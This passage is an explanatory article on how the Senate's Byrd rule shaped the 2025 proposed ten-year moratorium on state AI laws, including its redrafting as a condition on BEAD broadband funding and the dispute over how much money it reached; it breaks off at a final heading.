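# The Byrd rule and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

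## What the Byrd rule requires of a budget bill

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have barred states and cities from enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws for ten years. The Senate redrafted the moratorium to satisfy its budget rules, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

The Byrd rule, which led to the redrafting, is section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, named after its author, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia. It lets any senator object to "extraneous" matter, roughly anything that is not about money, in a bill that moves under reconciliation, the fast-track procedure for budget bills.

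### Why the moratorium went into a budget bill

Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because debate has no time limit and ending it takes three-fifths of the members. Reconciliation bills are an exception. The two chambers first adopt a budget resolution directing named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees' drafts then usually go into a single bill, which the Senate may debate for no more than 20 hours. *The Reconciliation Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that this limit removes the need for 60 votes to end debate, so a simple majority can pass the bill. Congress has enacted 24 reconciliation bills since 1980.

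Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, enough to pass a reconciliation bill but seven short of the 60 votes that ordinary legislation usually needs. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) judged that the moratorium almost certainly could not have passed as ordinary legislation, and suggested that this was why it went into the budget bill. Supporters also defended preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, on its merits. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican (Fortune, 2025), but he was unsure that the House moratorium could get through Senate procedure.

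Because reconciliation bills move quickly, lawmakers have long been tempted to add unrelated policy to them. In October 1985 Byrd complained that the Senate's reconciliation bill held 122 extraneous items. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2016), the Senate adopted the Byrd rule as an amendment by 96 votes to 0, and Congress made it permanent in 1990.

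### What the House passed

The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. In the text on the U.S. Congress website, section 43201 first gives the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 2034, to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (b) lists the permitted uses of the money, and subsection (c) is the moratorium. For ten years from enactment, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any law or regulation of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

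The bill defines automated decision systems to include any computational process built on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. This definition covers a good deal of software that few people would call AI.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House added the phrase about interstate commerce and an exemption for criminal penalties before the vote, so press accounts from mid-May quote an older text. The other exemption is narrower than some supporters claimed. Weil found no support in the text for their claim that it protected "generally applicable law". The wording supports his reading. To qualify, a law must meet all three requirements: its primary purpose and effect must be to clear the way for AI; it must put no substantive requirement on AI, with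 exceptions; and any fee must be reasonable, based on cost and no heavier on AI than on comparable systems. The words about generally applicable law are among the exceptions to the second requirement. A general consumer protection statute would still fail the first, because it was not written to speed up the adoption of AI. A supporter could reply that such a statute does not regulate AI and so never comes under the ban.

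States could still have passed AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* says they would have been unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them.

### The six definitions

The Byrd rule does not bind the House, which is how subsection (c) could pass there. In the Senate, a provision is extraneous if it meets any one of six definitions, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025):

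- (A) It changes neither outlays (money the Treasury actually pays out) nor revenues, counting changes made through the "terms and conditions" of paying or collecting.
- (B) It raises outlays or cuts revenues when the committee responsible has missed its budget target.
- (C) It lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it.
- (D) Its effects on outlays or revenues are "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary components.
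- (E) It adds to the deficit in a year beyond those the bill covers, and nothing else in the same title offsets the cost.
- (F) It recommends changes to Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programs.

The dispute over the moratorium ran on (A) and (D).

Under (A), the usual evidence is a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's budget analysts. Under a 1993 precedent, a provision can pass this test if CBO affirms that it would change outlays or revenues, even if CBO cannot estimate the amount. A provision whose costs and savings cancel out also passes. Short titles, tables of contents, findings and declarations of policy have all failed.

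A provision with no budgetary effect of its own may also be allowed if it is a term or condition of one that has such an effect. The statute does not define "term or condition," but past opinions of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, describe a qualifying term as necessary or essential to determining how the government distributes outlays or collects revenues. The Congressional Research Service's test is to remove the condition from the larger provision and see whether the cost estimate changes. For example, removing an income limit on a federal benefit would let more people qualify and raise the estimate, so the limit is a real term of the spending. If the estimate does not change, the condition is arguably extraneous.

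Subsection (c) has a weak case under this test because the $500 million appropriation does not depend on it. The Commerce Department would buy the same computer systems whether or not California enforced its AI laws, and no state stood to gain or lose any of the money. Weil acknowledged that state AI laws might indirectly affect the federal budget, perhaps through the prices agencies pay for AI products, but thought any such effect too remote to count. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to call a ten-year national ban a necessary condition of a departmental software upgrade.

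Definition (D) works differently because it requires comparing a provision's budgetary effects, which CBO can often estimate, with its policy effects, which have no agreed unit of measurement. A provision that changes the budget by billions of dollars can fail if its policy effects outweigh that change. The parliamentarian advised against a minimum wage increase on this ground in 2021. A provision with a very small budgetary effect can pass if it does hardly anything else. Each case depends on its own facts, so outcomes are hard to predict, and many disputes over the Byrd rule are about whether a provision's budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its policy.

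According to Weil, a genuine term or condition can satisfy the Byrd rule even if the provision's direct budget effects are incidental. But in the statute, the phrase "terms and conditions" appears only in (A). On the statute's face, a condition could affect spending enough to pass (A) and still fail (D) because the policy attached to it is so large, so anyone redrafting the moratorium had to consider both.

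### From the Byrd bath to the floor

Enforcement starts well before the bill reaches the floor. In a review that Senate staff call the Byrd bath, the parliamentarian hears arguments from both parties about disputed provisions and advises which ones break the rule. The process has no official steps and changes with every bill. Elizabeth MacDonough, parliamentarian since 2012, conducted it in 2025.

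The Byrd rule takes effect on the floor only if a senator gains recognition and raises a point of order, a formal objection, against particular text, which can be a whole subtitle or a single word. Before the presiding officer rules, any senator may move to waive the rule for that text, which takes 60 votes. Without a waiver, the presiding officer rules on the objection, on the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, the text is removed, no one may offer it again as an amendment, and the Senate continues with the rest of the bill. A senator can appeal the ruling, but overturning it also takes 60 votes.

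When the Senate waives the rule, it accepts that a provision violates it but keeps the provision in the bill this once. A successful appeal also keeps the provision in the bill, but it changes what the rule means from then on. Both are rare. According to the Congressional Research Service, presiding officers sustained 60 of 70 points of order at least in part from 1985 through 2015, and the Senate rejected 48 of 57 motions to waive.

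Even after a provision passes the Byrd bath, any senator may offer an ordinary amendment to strike it, and the amendment needs only a simple majority to pass. The Senate eventually removed the moratorium this way.

### What a majority can do with bad advice

The parliamentarian has no vote and issues no rulings. Legislative Procedure's *Parliamentarians Advise, Senators Decide* quotes the Senate's precedents: "The Chair rules on points of order, not the Parliamentarian." A majority that receives unwelcome advice therefore has choices, though each has drawbacks.

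Redrafting is the most constructive response to a Byrd rule objection. The sponsors rework the provision until federal money is a real part of it, then submit the new text for another review. This can weaken the policy, because a flat prohibition may have to become a condition that a state can avoid by declining the funds. It also gives opponents a second chance to argue against the provision.

Dropping the provision protects the rest of the bill, but the sponsors can then no longer use the faster budget process to pass it. They can try again with an ordinary bill, as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had indicated he would do with a similar measure, but that would need 60 votes. Keeping the text and waiving the rule also takes 60 votes. In 2025 that meant at least seven votes from non-Republicans, for a provision that leading Democrats were already attacking.

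The last option is to disregard the parliamentarian's advice, which is surprisingly easy procedurally. If the presiding officer rules that the provision complies, opponents need 60 votes to overturn the ruling. Weil pointed out that the majority can avoid even that vote by tabling the appeal, which takes only a simple majority. But the majority would lose the protection the 60-vote threshold gives it when it is next in the minority. If the chair can declare any policy budgetary, any later majority can pass what it likes through reconciliation. Earlier in 2025 John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had called overruling the parliamentarian on tax and border security provisions "totally akin to killing the filibuster." Weil thought Thune was unlikely to do for AI preemption what he would not do for his party's central priorities, and that seems right.

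The majority leadership can also replace the parliamentarian, whom it appoints, although the legal scholar Jonathan Gould notes in the *Yale Law Journal* that every new parliamentarian has previously served as a deputy or assistant in the office. Majority leaders of both parties have changed parliamentarians before, but none has done so since Harry Reid, a Democrat, appointed MacDonough. In June 2026, after she advised against $1 billion in security money linked to a White House ballroom, President Trump demanded that Thune fire her. Thune responded that her rulings "break both ways," according to Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026). Penley (2026) reported in *Thune pushes back on Trump's call to fire Senate parliamentarian* that he also argued firing her would not save the voter ID bill Trump wanted, because Republicans lacked the votes for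 it anyway.

### Advice without a record

Senators usually take the parliamentarian's advice, which makes it hard to track how the Byrd rule is applied. A formal precedent comes only from a ruling or an appeal on the floor, so when a committee redrafts or withdraws a provision after the Byrd bath, there is no precedent and usually no published explanation. A 2022 volume from the Senate Budget Committee discusses some of the older advice, including emails from the parliamentarian. Such material is not normally available for a current bill, and Roll Call found that the parliamentarian's office has a policy of not talking to the press.

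Outsiders therefore learn of the advice from party press releases and from reporters who have talked to Senate staff. Both parties have reasons to describe it in their own favor. Short announcements that a provision is in or out also tend to omit the interpretation of the text that the advice depended on, which mattered a great deal for the moratorium.

### The broadband program

The $500 million in the House bill was for federal computers, so it gave the federal government no leverage over the states. To get that leverage, the Senate's drafters turned in June 2025 to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD. Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion for grants to help states bring internet access to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, runs the program. States pass most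 of the money on to subgrantees, usually internet providers, which build the networks.

Federal money of this kind goes through three stages. An appropriation gives the agency budget authority, which is legal permission to make financial commitments. The agency obligates the money when it makes such a commitment, for instance by awarding a grant to a state. The outlay is the Treasury's payment, which for a construction program can come years later, so a state can hold a binding award and have received very little cash.

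Only the last stage, outlays, counts under the Byrd rule, so a provision that changes budget authority without changing outlays is extraneous under (A). For a state, how much a new condition can hurt depends on the stage its money has reached. If NTIA has not yet obligated the money, the condition governs who may have a grant. Once NTIA has obligated it, the condition has force only if the agency can withhold payment or deobligate the grant, which means withdrawing a commitment on which the state and its internet providers may already have based their plans.

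## Rewriting the moratorium as a condition on broadband money

Weil published his case against the House moratorium on May 30, 2025, six days before the Senate Commerce Committee released a rewrite. He found no real link between the ban and the $500 million for federal computers. He also compared the ban with two proposals from 2021 that MacDonough had advised against, even though they would have affected the federal budget far more directly.

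### The proposals that failed in 2021

One proposal would have raised the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, CBO estimated that a nearly identical bill would add $76.9 billion to federal deficits over ten years, directly affect 17 million workers, and leave 1.4 million more people out of work by the last year of the phase-in. Roll Call's *Senate parliamentarian nixes minimum wage boost in aid package* (2021) described the budget effect as significant, but MacDonough judged it "merely incidental" to the policy of raising wages.

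Senator Bernie Sanders thought this was inconsistent. According to The Washington Times (2021), he pointed out that the wage increase affected the budget more than Arctic oil drilling, which Republicans had passed through reconciliation in 2017. His argument depends on a larger budget effect making a provision safer under the Byrd rule. It may not under definition (D), because a new national wage floor is a very large policy.

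The other proposal offered legal status or work permits to certain undocumented immigrants. MacDonough reportedly called this a "tremendous and enduring policy change" that outweighed its effects on the budget. In 2021, Lindsey Graham praised her advice and said that major policy changes did not belong in reconciliation. He was chair of the Senate Budget Committee by the time the Senate considered the AI moratorium.

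Weil reasoned that a near-total ban on state AI laws was also a major regulatory choice, with a much weaker connection to federal money than either of the 2021 proposals. The argument is hard to answer when applied to the House text. But both 2021 proposals would have changed the law directly, for employers in one case and immigrants in the other, so neither shows what happens when Congress offers money and attaches the policy as a condition.

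### The health insurance mandate in 2015

Two of the parliamentarian's opinions from 2015 are more useful to a drafter. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a tax penalty. In 2015 the House passed a reconciliation bill repealing both the requirement and the penalty. The Congressional Research Service reprints the parliamentarian's advice on each later version.

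Repeal of the mandate failed under definition (D). The parliamentarian put the net savings at about $147 billion over ten years if Congress also repealed a parallel mandate on employers, but found them "dwarfed" by the mandate's effect on 270 million people. She also recalled that her office had agreed in 2009 that a reconciliation bill could not properly create the mandate, and she reasoned that such a bill could not repeal it either. The same email said that reconciliation can generally adjust formulas and definitions that have a budgetary effect, which left the Senate a way forward.

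The Senate's next version left the mandate in law and cut the penalty to zero. Some argued that this amounted to repeal, since people could ignore the mandate without paying anything. The parliamentarian acknowledged a policy impact but advised that the new version complied with the Byrd rule. She wrote that the penalties were "inherently budgetary" and that the mandates themselves would remain. Cutting the penalties to zero would reduce the deficit by $130.2 billion, counting lower federal spending. Congress eliminated the individual penalty in its 2017 tax law, also through reconciliation.

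The two versions involved similar sums and had similar practical results for someone without insurance, but the House version changed a legal duty while the Senate version changed an amount of money. A drafter who wants a policy result through reconciliation should therefore leave the legal duty in place and change a rate, formula or eligibility rule that already affects federal spending or revenue.

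The insurance mandate had a penalty that already raised revenue and could be adjusted, but no federal payment depended on whether Colorado or California regulated AI. The Senate's drafters therefore had to provide money before they could attach a condition to it.

### The Senate draft of June 5

Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, released its part of the bill on June 5. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change from the House version, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) includes the full text of the AI section.

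The draft first appropriated $500 million to BEAD for fiscal 2025, on top of the program's existing money and available until spent. The House had given the same sum to the Commerce Department for its own computers, but the draft directed it to the states, whose laws the moratorium targeted.

Next, the draft made AI infrastructure an eligible use of BEAD grants. It expanded the definition of a BEAD "project", which had meant building broadband networks, to also cover infrastructure for AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. A state could then spend BEAD money on something related to the condition.

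Subsection (p) made the moratorium a funding condition by prohibiting NTIA from obligating BEAD money to any state or locality that was "not in compliance with subsection (q)." Subsection (q) barred enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years, in wording close to the House's. Other clauses let NTIA deobligate the grants of a state that broke the moratorium and required states to certify compliance in the reports they already owed the agency.

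Most early readers took the rewritten moratorium for a simple funding condition. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* treated the House ban as dropped, and Axios described the new text as withholding broadband money from states that wanted to regulate AI.

### A ban that did not depend on the money

In *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025), Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that subsection (q) of the June 5 draft was a free-standing ban rather than a condition on funding. The subsection began "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" and did not mention money. An "eligible entity" is in effect any state, whether or not it takes a grant. On this reading, a state that turned down all the money would still have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

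Subsection (p) and the deobligation clause then look like penalties for breaking a ban that already applied to everyone. Alvarez noted that, oddly, these penalties would seldom matter, because nearly every state would comply simply by obeying federal law. They might apply only if a state resisted the ban until a court ordered it to comply.

The wording supports this reading, although Alvarez called it largely unconfirmed and said a court might read the subsection more narrowly. The heading of subsection (p), which a supporter could cite in response, described the "receipt of funds" as "conditioned on compliance with moratorium." That heading describes what a state must do to get the money and does not release a state that declines it from subsection (q).

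This was a serious defect under the Byrd rule because the draft had put the House ban inside a grant program without making the ban depend on the grants. If Congress had deleted the $500 million, subsection (q) would still have bound the states.

### The text that the parliamentarian cleared

On Saturday, June 21, Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee announced that the AI provision had passed the Byrd rule review. MacDonough had cleared a revised text that the committee had not yet published, but much of the coverage described the provision as it stood in the June 5 draft. Axios (2025) reported on June 23 that it had seen the approved wording, which called the measure a "temporary pause" instead of a "moratorium."

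The committee published a text with these features on June 25. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress identified the changes in that text as the ones that satisfied the parliamentarian. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, mentioned "technical edits" to the committee's whole part of the bill, so the published wording may differ slightly from the version MacDonough reviewed.

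The new name changed little, since the pause still lasted ten years. Cruz had also used this language from the start. MLex's *Cruz releases reconciliation text with 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025) shows that on June 5 his plan described states "temporarily" pausing enforcement, while the bill text said "moratorium."

The change to subsection (q) mattered much more. It limited the pause to states and localities "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law. A state that received no such money could keep enforcing its AI laws. This answered the objection that the ban was not tied to funding, but it opened a new dispute about whether the condition also covered existing BEAD money.

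The revised text also set aside $25 million for master services agreements, which fix prices and terms for later purchases. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), the money came out of the $500 million, and NTIA was to use it to negotiate with suppliers of AI infrastructure. A new subsection (r) required each state to certify that its subgrantees were using these agreements or had found others at least as cost-effective. The Center for American Progress considered this obligation fairly trivial compared with the pause on AI laws.

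Sources told Axios that the $25 million was one reason the provision survived the Byrd bath. Axios also reported, based on information from Democratic committee staff, that the provision got through because individual parts of it now had CBO scores showing a small budgetary impact. Both are secondhand explanations of MacDonough's decision. They also fit definition (A) better than (D), because a small score shows that a provision affects the budget but not whether that effect is incidental to the policy.

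### What became public of her advice

Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, made the announcement in a press release. According to the summary in MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025), the AI provision would not face a 60-vote point of order under the Byrd rule. The parliamentarian's advice, according to the release, "is not a judgement on the relative merits of a particular policy."

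The Washington Times (2025) noted that the Democrats who announced MacDonough's decisions had not shared her full rationale. Her advice implies that the revised text passed both (A) and (D), but how she weighed the budget effect against the policy is not public.

Lawyers at Covington, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech, called the decision a "surprise move." They thought that tying the restrictions to federal spending had helped secure a favorable opinion. That is a sensible inference from the order of events, not an explanation from the parliamentarian.

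### Whether any conditional version could comply

Supporters argued under definition (A) that Congress decides who may receive federal money and on what terms. The Congressional Research Service says that eligibility criteria typically qualify as necessary terms and conditions. Cruz said in a statement to CFO Dive that under the cleared provision, states "that voluntarily seek these funds must agree to temporarily pause AI regulations." On this view, a pause on AI laws is an eligibility rule, like an income limit on a benefit.

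The comparison with an income limit is stronger under past advice than under the Congressional Research Service's check of the cost estimate. Past advice requires a qualifying term to affect who gets the money, and the pause would plainly have affected which states got the new money. Removing an income limit raises the cost estimate, but removing the AI pause might have changed it very little, because the Treasury could still have paid out close to $500 million if other states took the shares that some refused.

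Critics relied mainly on definition (D). In a June 12 letter to Senate leaders, 27 House Democrats led by Doris Matsui of California called the condition in the June 5 draft a "sweeping policy change" that "plainly violates the Byrd rule" (Broadband Breakfast, *House Dems Don’t Want BEAD Money Conditioned on AI Moratorium*, 2025). The Center for American Progress argued that even a narrower version, which states could really decline, would probably fail. It said the provision used "a budgetary incentive to trigger nonbudgetary action."

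The think tank said that the condition was incidental to the funding, but the test in definition (D) is whether the budget effects are incidental to the policy. This wording error doesn't undermine its argument that the $500 million was there for the sake of the pause. If a $76.9 billion effect was incidental to a minimum wage increase, an effect about 150 times smaller could easily be incidental to ten years without enforceable state AI laws.

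Advice from 2017 also supports the critics. That year's tax bill would have extended a tax benefit for education costs to homeschooling, which is a common kind of eligibility rule. MacDonough advised that it violated (D) because it was a "large policy change" whose budget effect was probably quite small, according to the Congressional Research Service. This suggests that being a term or condition protects a provision less than Weil thought, unless the homeschooling rule was not a necessary term.

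Other conditions on federal money failed in the same review that cleared the AI pause. Roll Call's *Injunction, immigration provisions caught in ‘Byrd rule’ review* (2025) reported that MacDonough advised against a limit on certain grants to "sanctuary cities" that did not comply with federal immigration law. She also advised against making states with high error rates in their food stamp payments cover 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs. The Washington Times guessed that she saw this proposal more as a way to make states reduce their errors than as a direct spending cut.

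The closest parallel came on June 26, with a Medicaid provision that would have lowered the federal share of certain costs from 90 to 80 percent in states that used their own funds to cover undocumented people. The provision would have directly changed a federal payment rate and used federal money to discourage a state policy. *Byrd Rule Violations Continue to Mount* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2025) lists it as also needing 60 votes. The release gave no reason, so nothing public explains why this condition failed and the AI pause passed. The Medicaid case shows that making a policy a condition of federal money was not enough by itself to avoid the 60-vote requirement.

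The supporters have the stronger argument on (A), at least for the revised text, because a state that took none of the money kept its laws. Definition (D) is harder to judge, and the answer depends largely on how much money a state would lose by refusing. After the $25 million set-aside, $475 million remained, or about $8.5 million for each of the 56 states and territories in BEAD if divided evenly. A state that valued its AI laws could give that up. The budget effect would have been small, but the policy effect might have been small too. If refusing also meant losing a share of the original $42.45 billion, few states could have afforded it, and the pause would have come close to the national ban that the House had passed.

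## Whether the condition reached $500 million or $42 billion

The text that the Senate Commerce Committee published on June 25 could support either figure. To separate the new $500 million from the $42.45 billion that Congress gave BEAD in 2021, the drafters applied the pause on AI laws only to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law. NTIA had already obligated all of the older money, so the condition seemed to cover only the new money. But NTIA could withdraw the older money and award it again, and the states had not yet committed any of it to internet providers. Critics argued that awarding the money again or committing it to providers could bring it under the condition.

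### Money awarded but not paid out

NTIA had divided the $42.45 billion among 56 states and territories, from $27 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, wrote in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) that the agency had obligated all of it by the end of 2024, but that states still could not use most of their money without further approvals.

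Those approvals became harder to predict on June 9, when NTIA changed the rules for choosing internet providers. States had until September 4 to run another round of bidding and submit new final plans. Democrats and advocates quoted in Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025) said this delay and the bill's wording together put all of the broadband money at risk.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, used Utah as her example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. Utah had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to disclose when consumers are dealing with generative AI. If NTIA had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah's share of the $500 million would have been about $3.7 million, or $3.5 million after the $25 million set-aside for purchasing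 agreements.

### The four clauses

Four clauses of the June 25 text determined how much of Utah's money depended on its AI laws:

- Subsection (p) barred NTIA, from the date of enactment, from obligating BEAD money for the expenditures of any state, locality "or any other subgrantee" that was out of compliance with the pause.
- Subsection (q) was the pause. For ten years, a state or locality to which NTIA obligated BEAD money after enactment could not enforce its AI laws.
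- Paragraph (a)(4) let NTIA deobligate "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity" that did not comply with the pause. It set no limit on when NTIA had awarded the funds or which appropriation they came from.
- Paragraph (a)(5) required every state in the program to certify, in its initial, semiannual and final reports to NTIA, that it was complying.

Both (p) and (q) described the money as made available under "this section," which is the whole BEAD statute and covers the original $42.45 billion as well as the new appropriation. Weiner pointed out that a cross-reference to the subsection with the new money would have limited the condition to $500 million and "would have been simple" to draft.

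The committee had narrowed the pause in subsection (q), but it had arguably widened the funding bar in subsection (p). The June 5 draft stopped NTIA from obligating money to a state that broke the moratorium. The new draft added the words about expenditures and subgrantees, which, as the Center for American Progress noted, could extend the test to the point where a state spends its grant.

### Cruz: only the new money

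Cruz maintained that a state had to pause its AI laws only if it chose to take some of the new money. The Senate Commerce Committee called the provision an "optional $500 million state AI program" and, in a release, described the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states." Broadband Breakfast asked Cruz's office whether states that refused the pause would still have access to BEAD funding. A spokesperson replied that NTIA had already obligated all BEAD funds and that "CBO has confirmed this applies only to the unobligated $500M."

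On this reading, Utah could turn down $3.5 million in new money, keep its $317 million and go on enforcing its disclosure law. If it took the new money and then violated the pause, it would lose only the new money.

The dates in (p) and (q) support Cruz's position, as long as the older money stays where it is. The CBO claim is weaker evidence than it seems, because it came from Cruz's office and because even an accurate account of CBO's view would not settle what the text meant in law. CBO estimates what a bill will cost, and its assumptions about a clause do not bind NTIA or a court.

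### The Institute for Law & AI: the whole grant of any state that accepts

In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with Cruz about (p) but not about deobligation. They pointed out that (a)(4) amended BEAD's general rules for withdrawing grants, so it covered "all $42.45 billion in previously obligated BEAD funding." A state that took any of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose all its BEAD funding.

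By accepting $3.5 million, Utah would have put $317 million at risk, about 90 times as much. An accidental violation was also quite possible, because the bill defined automated decision systems so broadly that a Utah regulator could have broken the pause with a rule they didn't think of as an AI law. Cantwell warned in a memo that this definition could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

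Refusing the new money would have protected Utah in most circumstances, but Bullock and Arnold identified an exception. NTIA could already deobligate a grant for poor performance or for wasteful or fraudulent spending. If it did so and then awarded the money to Utah again, the new award would come after enactment, so it would be conditional on the pause.

This is the most convincing of the three readings because it gives effect to the dates in (p) and (q) and relies on a clause that had no date.

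### Cantwell: even the states that refuse

Cantwell and the Center for American Progress argued that a state could not be sure of avoiding the condition by refusing the new money. Their argument relied on the difference between NTIA awarding money to a state and the state awarding it to internet providers. NTIA had obligated $317 million to Utah, but Utah had not obligated it to any provider. Cantwell argued that, because subsection (p) mentioned subgrantees' expenditures, Utah could not commit the money to a provider until the state certified that it was complying with the pause.

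According to her memo, if Utah did not comply, NTIA could deobligate the $317 million under (a)(4) and offer it back on the condition that Utah accept the pause. If Utah still refused, the money could go only to states that had certified they would suspend their own AI laws. In the release *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old*, Senate Commerce Committee Democrats, led by Cantwell, predicted that the text would probably lead to "a nationwide AI moratorium."

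The certification is the weak point, because subsection (q) bound only a state or locality to which BEAD money was obligated after enactment. If Utah took no new BEAD money, it had no duty under (q) and could truthfully certify that it was in compliance. Its contracts with internet providers would not obviously change this, because they would commit money to companies, not to Utah.

The Center for American Progress accepted that such a state could certify compliance, but worried that NTIA might reject the certification. The state then couldn't spend its grant and would have little recourse except a lawsuit. Weiner's account of the agency makes this more plausible. NTIA can attach new terms when it approves a state's plans, and the June 9 changes showed that it thought it could amend existing awards. Its BEAD decisions are also exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis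 for challenging a federal agency in court, so a state would have to meet a higher standard to overturn them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the critics further reason to worry when he posted, on the day the committee released its text, that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws." An optional program worth $3.5 million to Utah was unlikely to do that. The Center for American Progress thought the most realistic danger was that NTIA, part of Lutnick's department, would hold up a state's final plan until the state agreed to the pause. Utah might have given in even if it had the better legal argument, because its broadband projects would have had to wait for the courts.

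### Why the amount mattered under the Byrd rule

Under definition (A), the pause had to be a term or condition of federal spending. It could reasonably be called a term of the new $500 million. The argument that it was also a term of the older grants was much weaker, because Congress had appropriated that money four years earlier without any rule about AI, and every state already had a grant agreement.

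Supporters were assuring senators that no state would lose its existing grant by refusing the pause. That made it hard for them to count the $42.45 billion as part of the provision's budget effect, because doing so meant arguing that some states might lose their grants under the new terms.

The wider reading also put the provision at greater risk under definition (D). If the condition covered more of the old money, more states would have to suspend their laws, but the bill would still provide only $500 million.

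### The review reopens

MacDonough met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of June 25, four days after Democrats announced the first clearance. According to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*, Cantwell said the next day that MacDonough had expressed concern that the provision might violate the Senate's reconciliation rules. Asked whether Cruz now had to rewrite it, Cantwell said that was the request, then added, "I don't know what they said, but yeah, that's what's going on."

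In Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican opponent of the pause, said he understood that MacDonough had reopened her review, which he called "unusual but wonderful." Thune said only "we'll see" when asked if the provision was going back to her. A source told Axios that the difficulty was whether the text tied the pause to the $42 billion or the $500 million. Cruz's spokesperson refused to discuss private consultations and told Democrats not to "wishcast in public."

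The named sources for the rewrite request were two senators who wanted the provision to fail. An announcement the next day, Friday, June 27, supported their main point. Senate Democrats reported that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, but only if its conditions were limited to the new $500 million, according to the release quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

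Cruz kept his provision in the bill, but the critics established that it could stay only if it did not apply to the older funding. The announcement did not specify whose reading of the June 25 text was correct. MacDonough did not need to decide this, because Cruz could redraft the text to remove the ambiguity.

### What the rewrite fixed

The Center for American Progress dated the revised text to June 27 and judged that it dealt with nearly every funding problem the Center had raised. Its remaining concern was that the phrase introducing the new appropriation, "In addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated to the Program," might still extend the condition to all BEAD funding. This concern seems slight. The same phrase was in the June 5 draft that TCAI reproduced, and it naturally means that the $500 million adds to the older money and does not replace it.

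Arnold and Bullock (2025), in the Institute for Law & AI memo *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, concluded on June 26 that a court would most likely, though not certainly, read the provision as affecting all $42.45 billion. When they published the memo, they added a note that its concerns were still relevant to the latest version of the bill as of 2:50 p.m. on June 30.

The two assessments conflict less when states that refused the new money are considered separately from those that took it. The rewrite protected states that refused much better, but a state that accepted could still lose its older grant. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported on June 30 that the existing language let the Commerce Department deobligate a state's money if the state had received any of the new funding and violated the pause. Cruz's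 office maintained that states could lose BEAD funding only if they took the extra money. That effectively accepts the institute's point about states that took it, and it is hard to reconcile with the office's statement five days earlier that the provision applied only to the $500 million.

The later compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, used the kind of cross-reference Weiner had recommended. It limited (p), (q) and the certification to states that received money from the new appropriation. The deobligation clause also applied only to those states, but it still let NTIA withdraw their "grant funds" without specifying which ones. Utah could have refused the $3.5 million safely, but accepting it would still have put the $317 million at risk.

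Such a clause probably did not meet the test in the Democrats' release. If Utah could lose $317 million in older funds for enforcing an AI law, then in practice those funds were subject to the condition too. A supporter could respond that the condition applied only to states that wanted the new money, and that those states had agreed to losing the old grant as a penalty. Broadband Breakfast reported that MacDonough had affirmed the existing provision on Friday. Nothing public shows whether she considered the deobligation clause separately.

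On June 30, Cantwell's office made a different argument about states that refused the money. It said Lutnick could distribute the $500 million by formula, as part of each state's BEAD allocation, and withhold approval of a state's broadband plan until the state accepted its share. Cruz's office answered that she was "still wrong." Her argument now depended on how Lutnick would use his power to approve the plans, which a cross-reference to the new appropriation could not control.

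### Whether AI companies could sue

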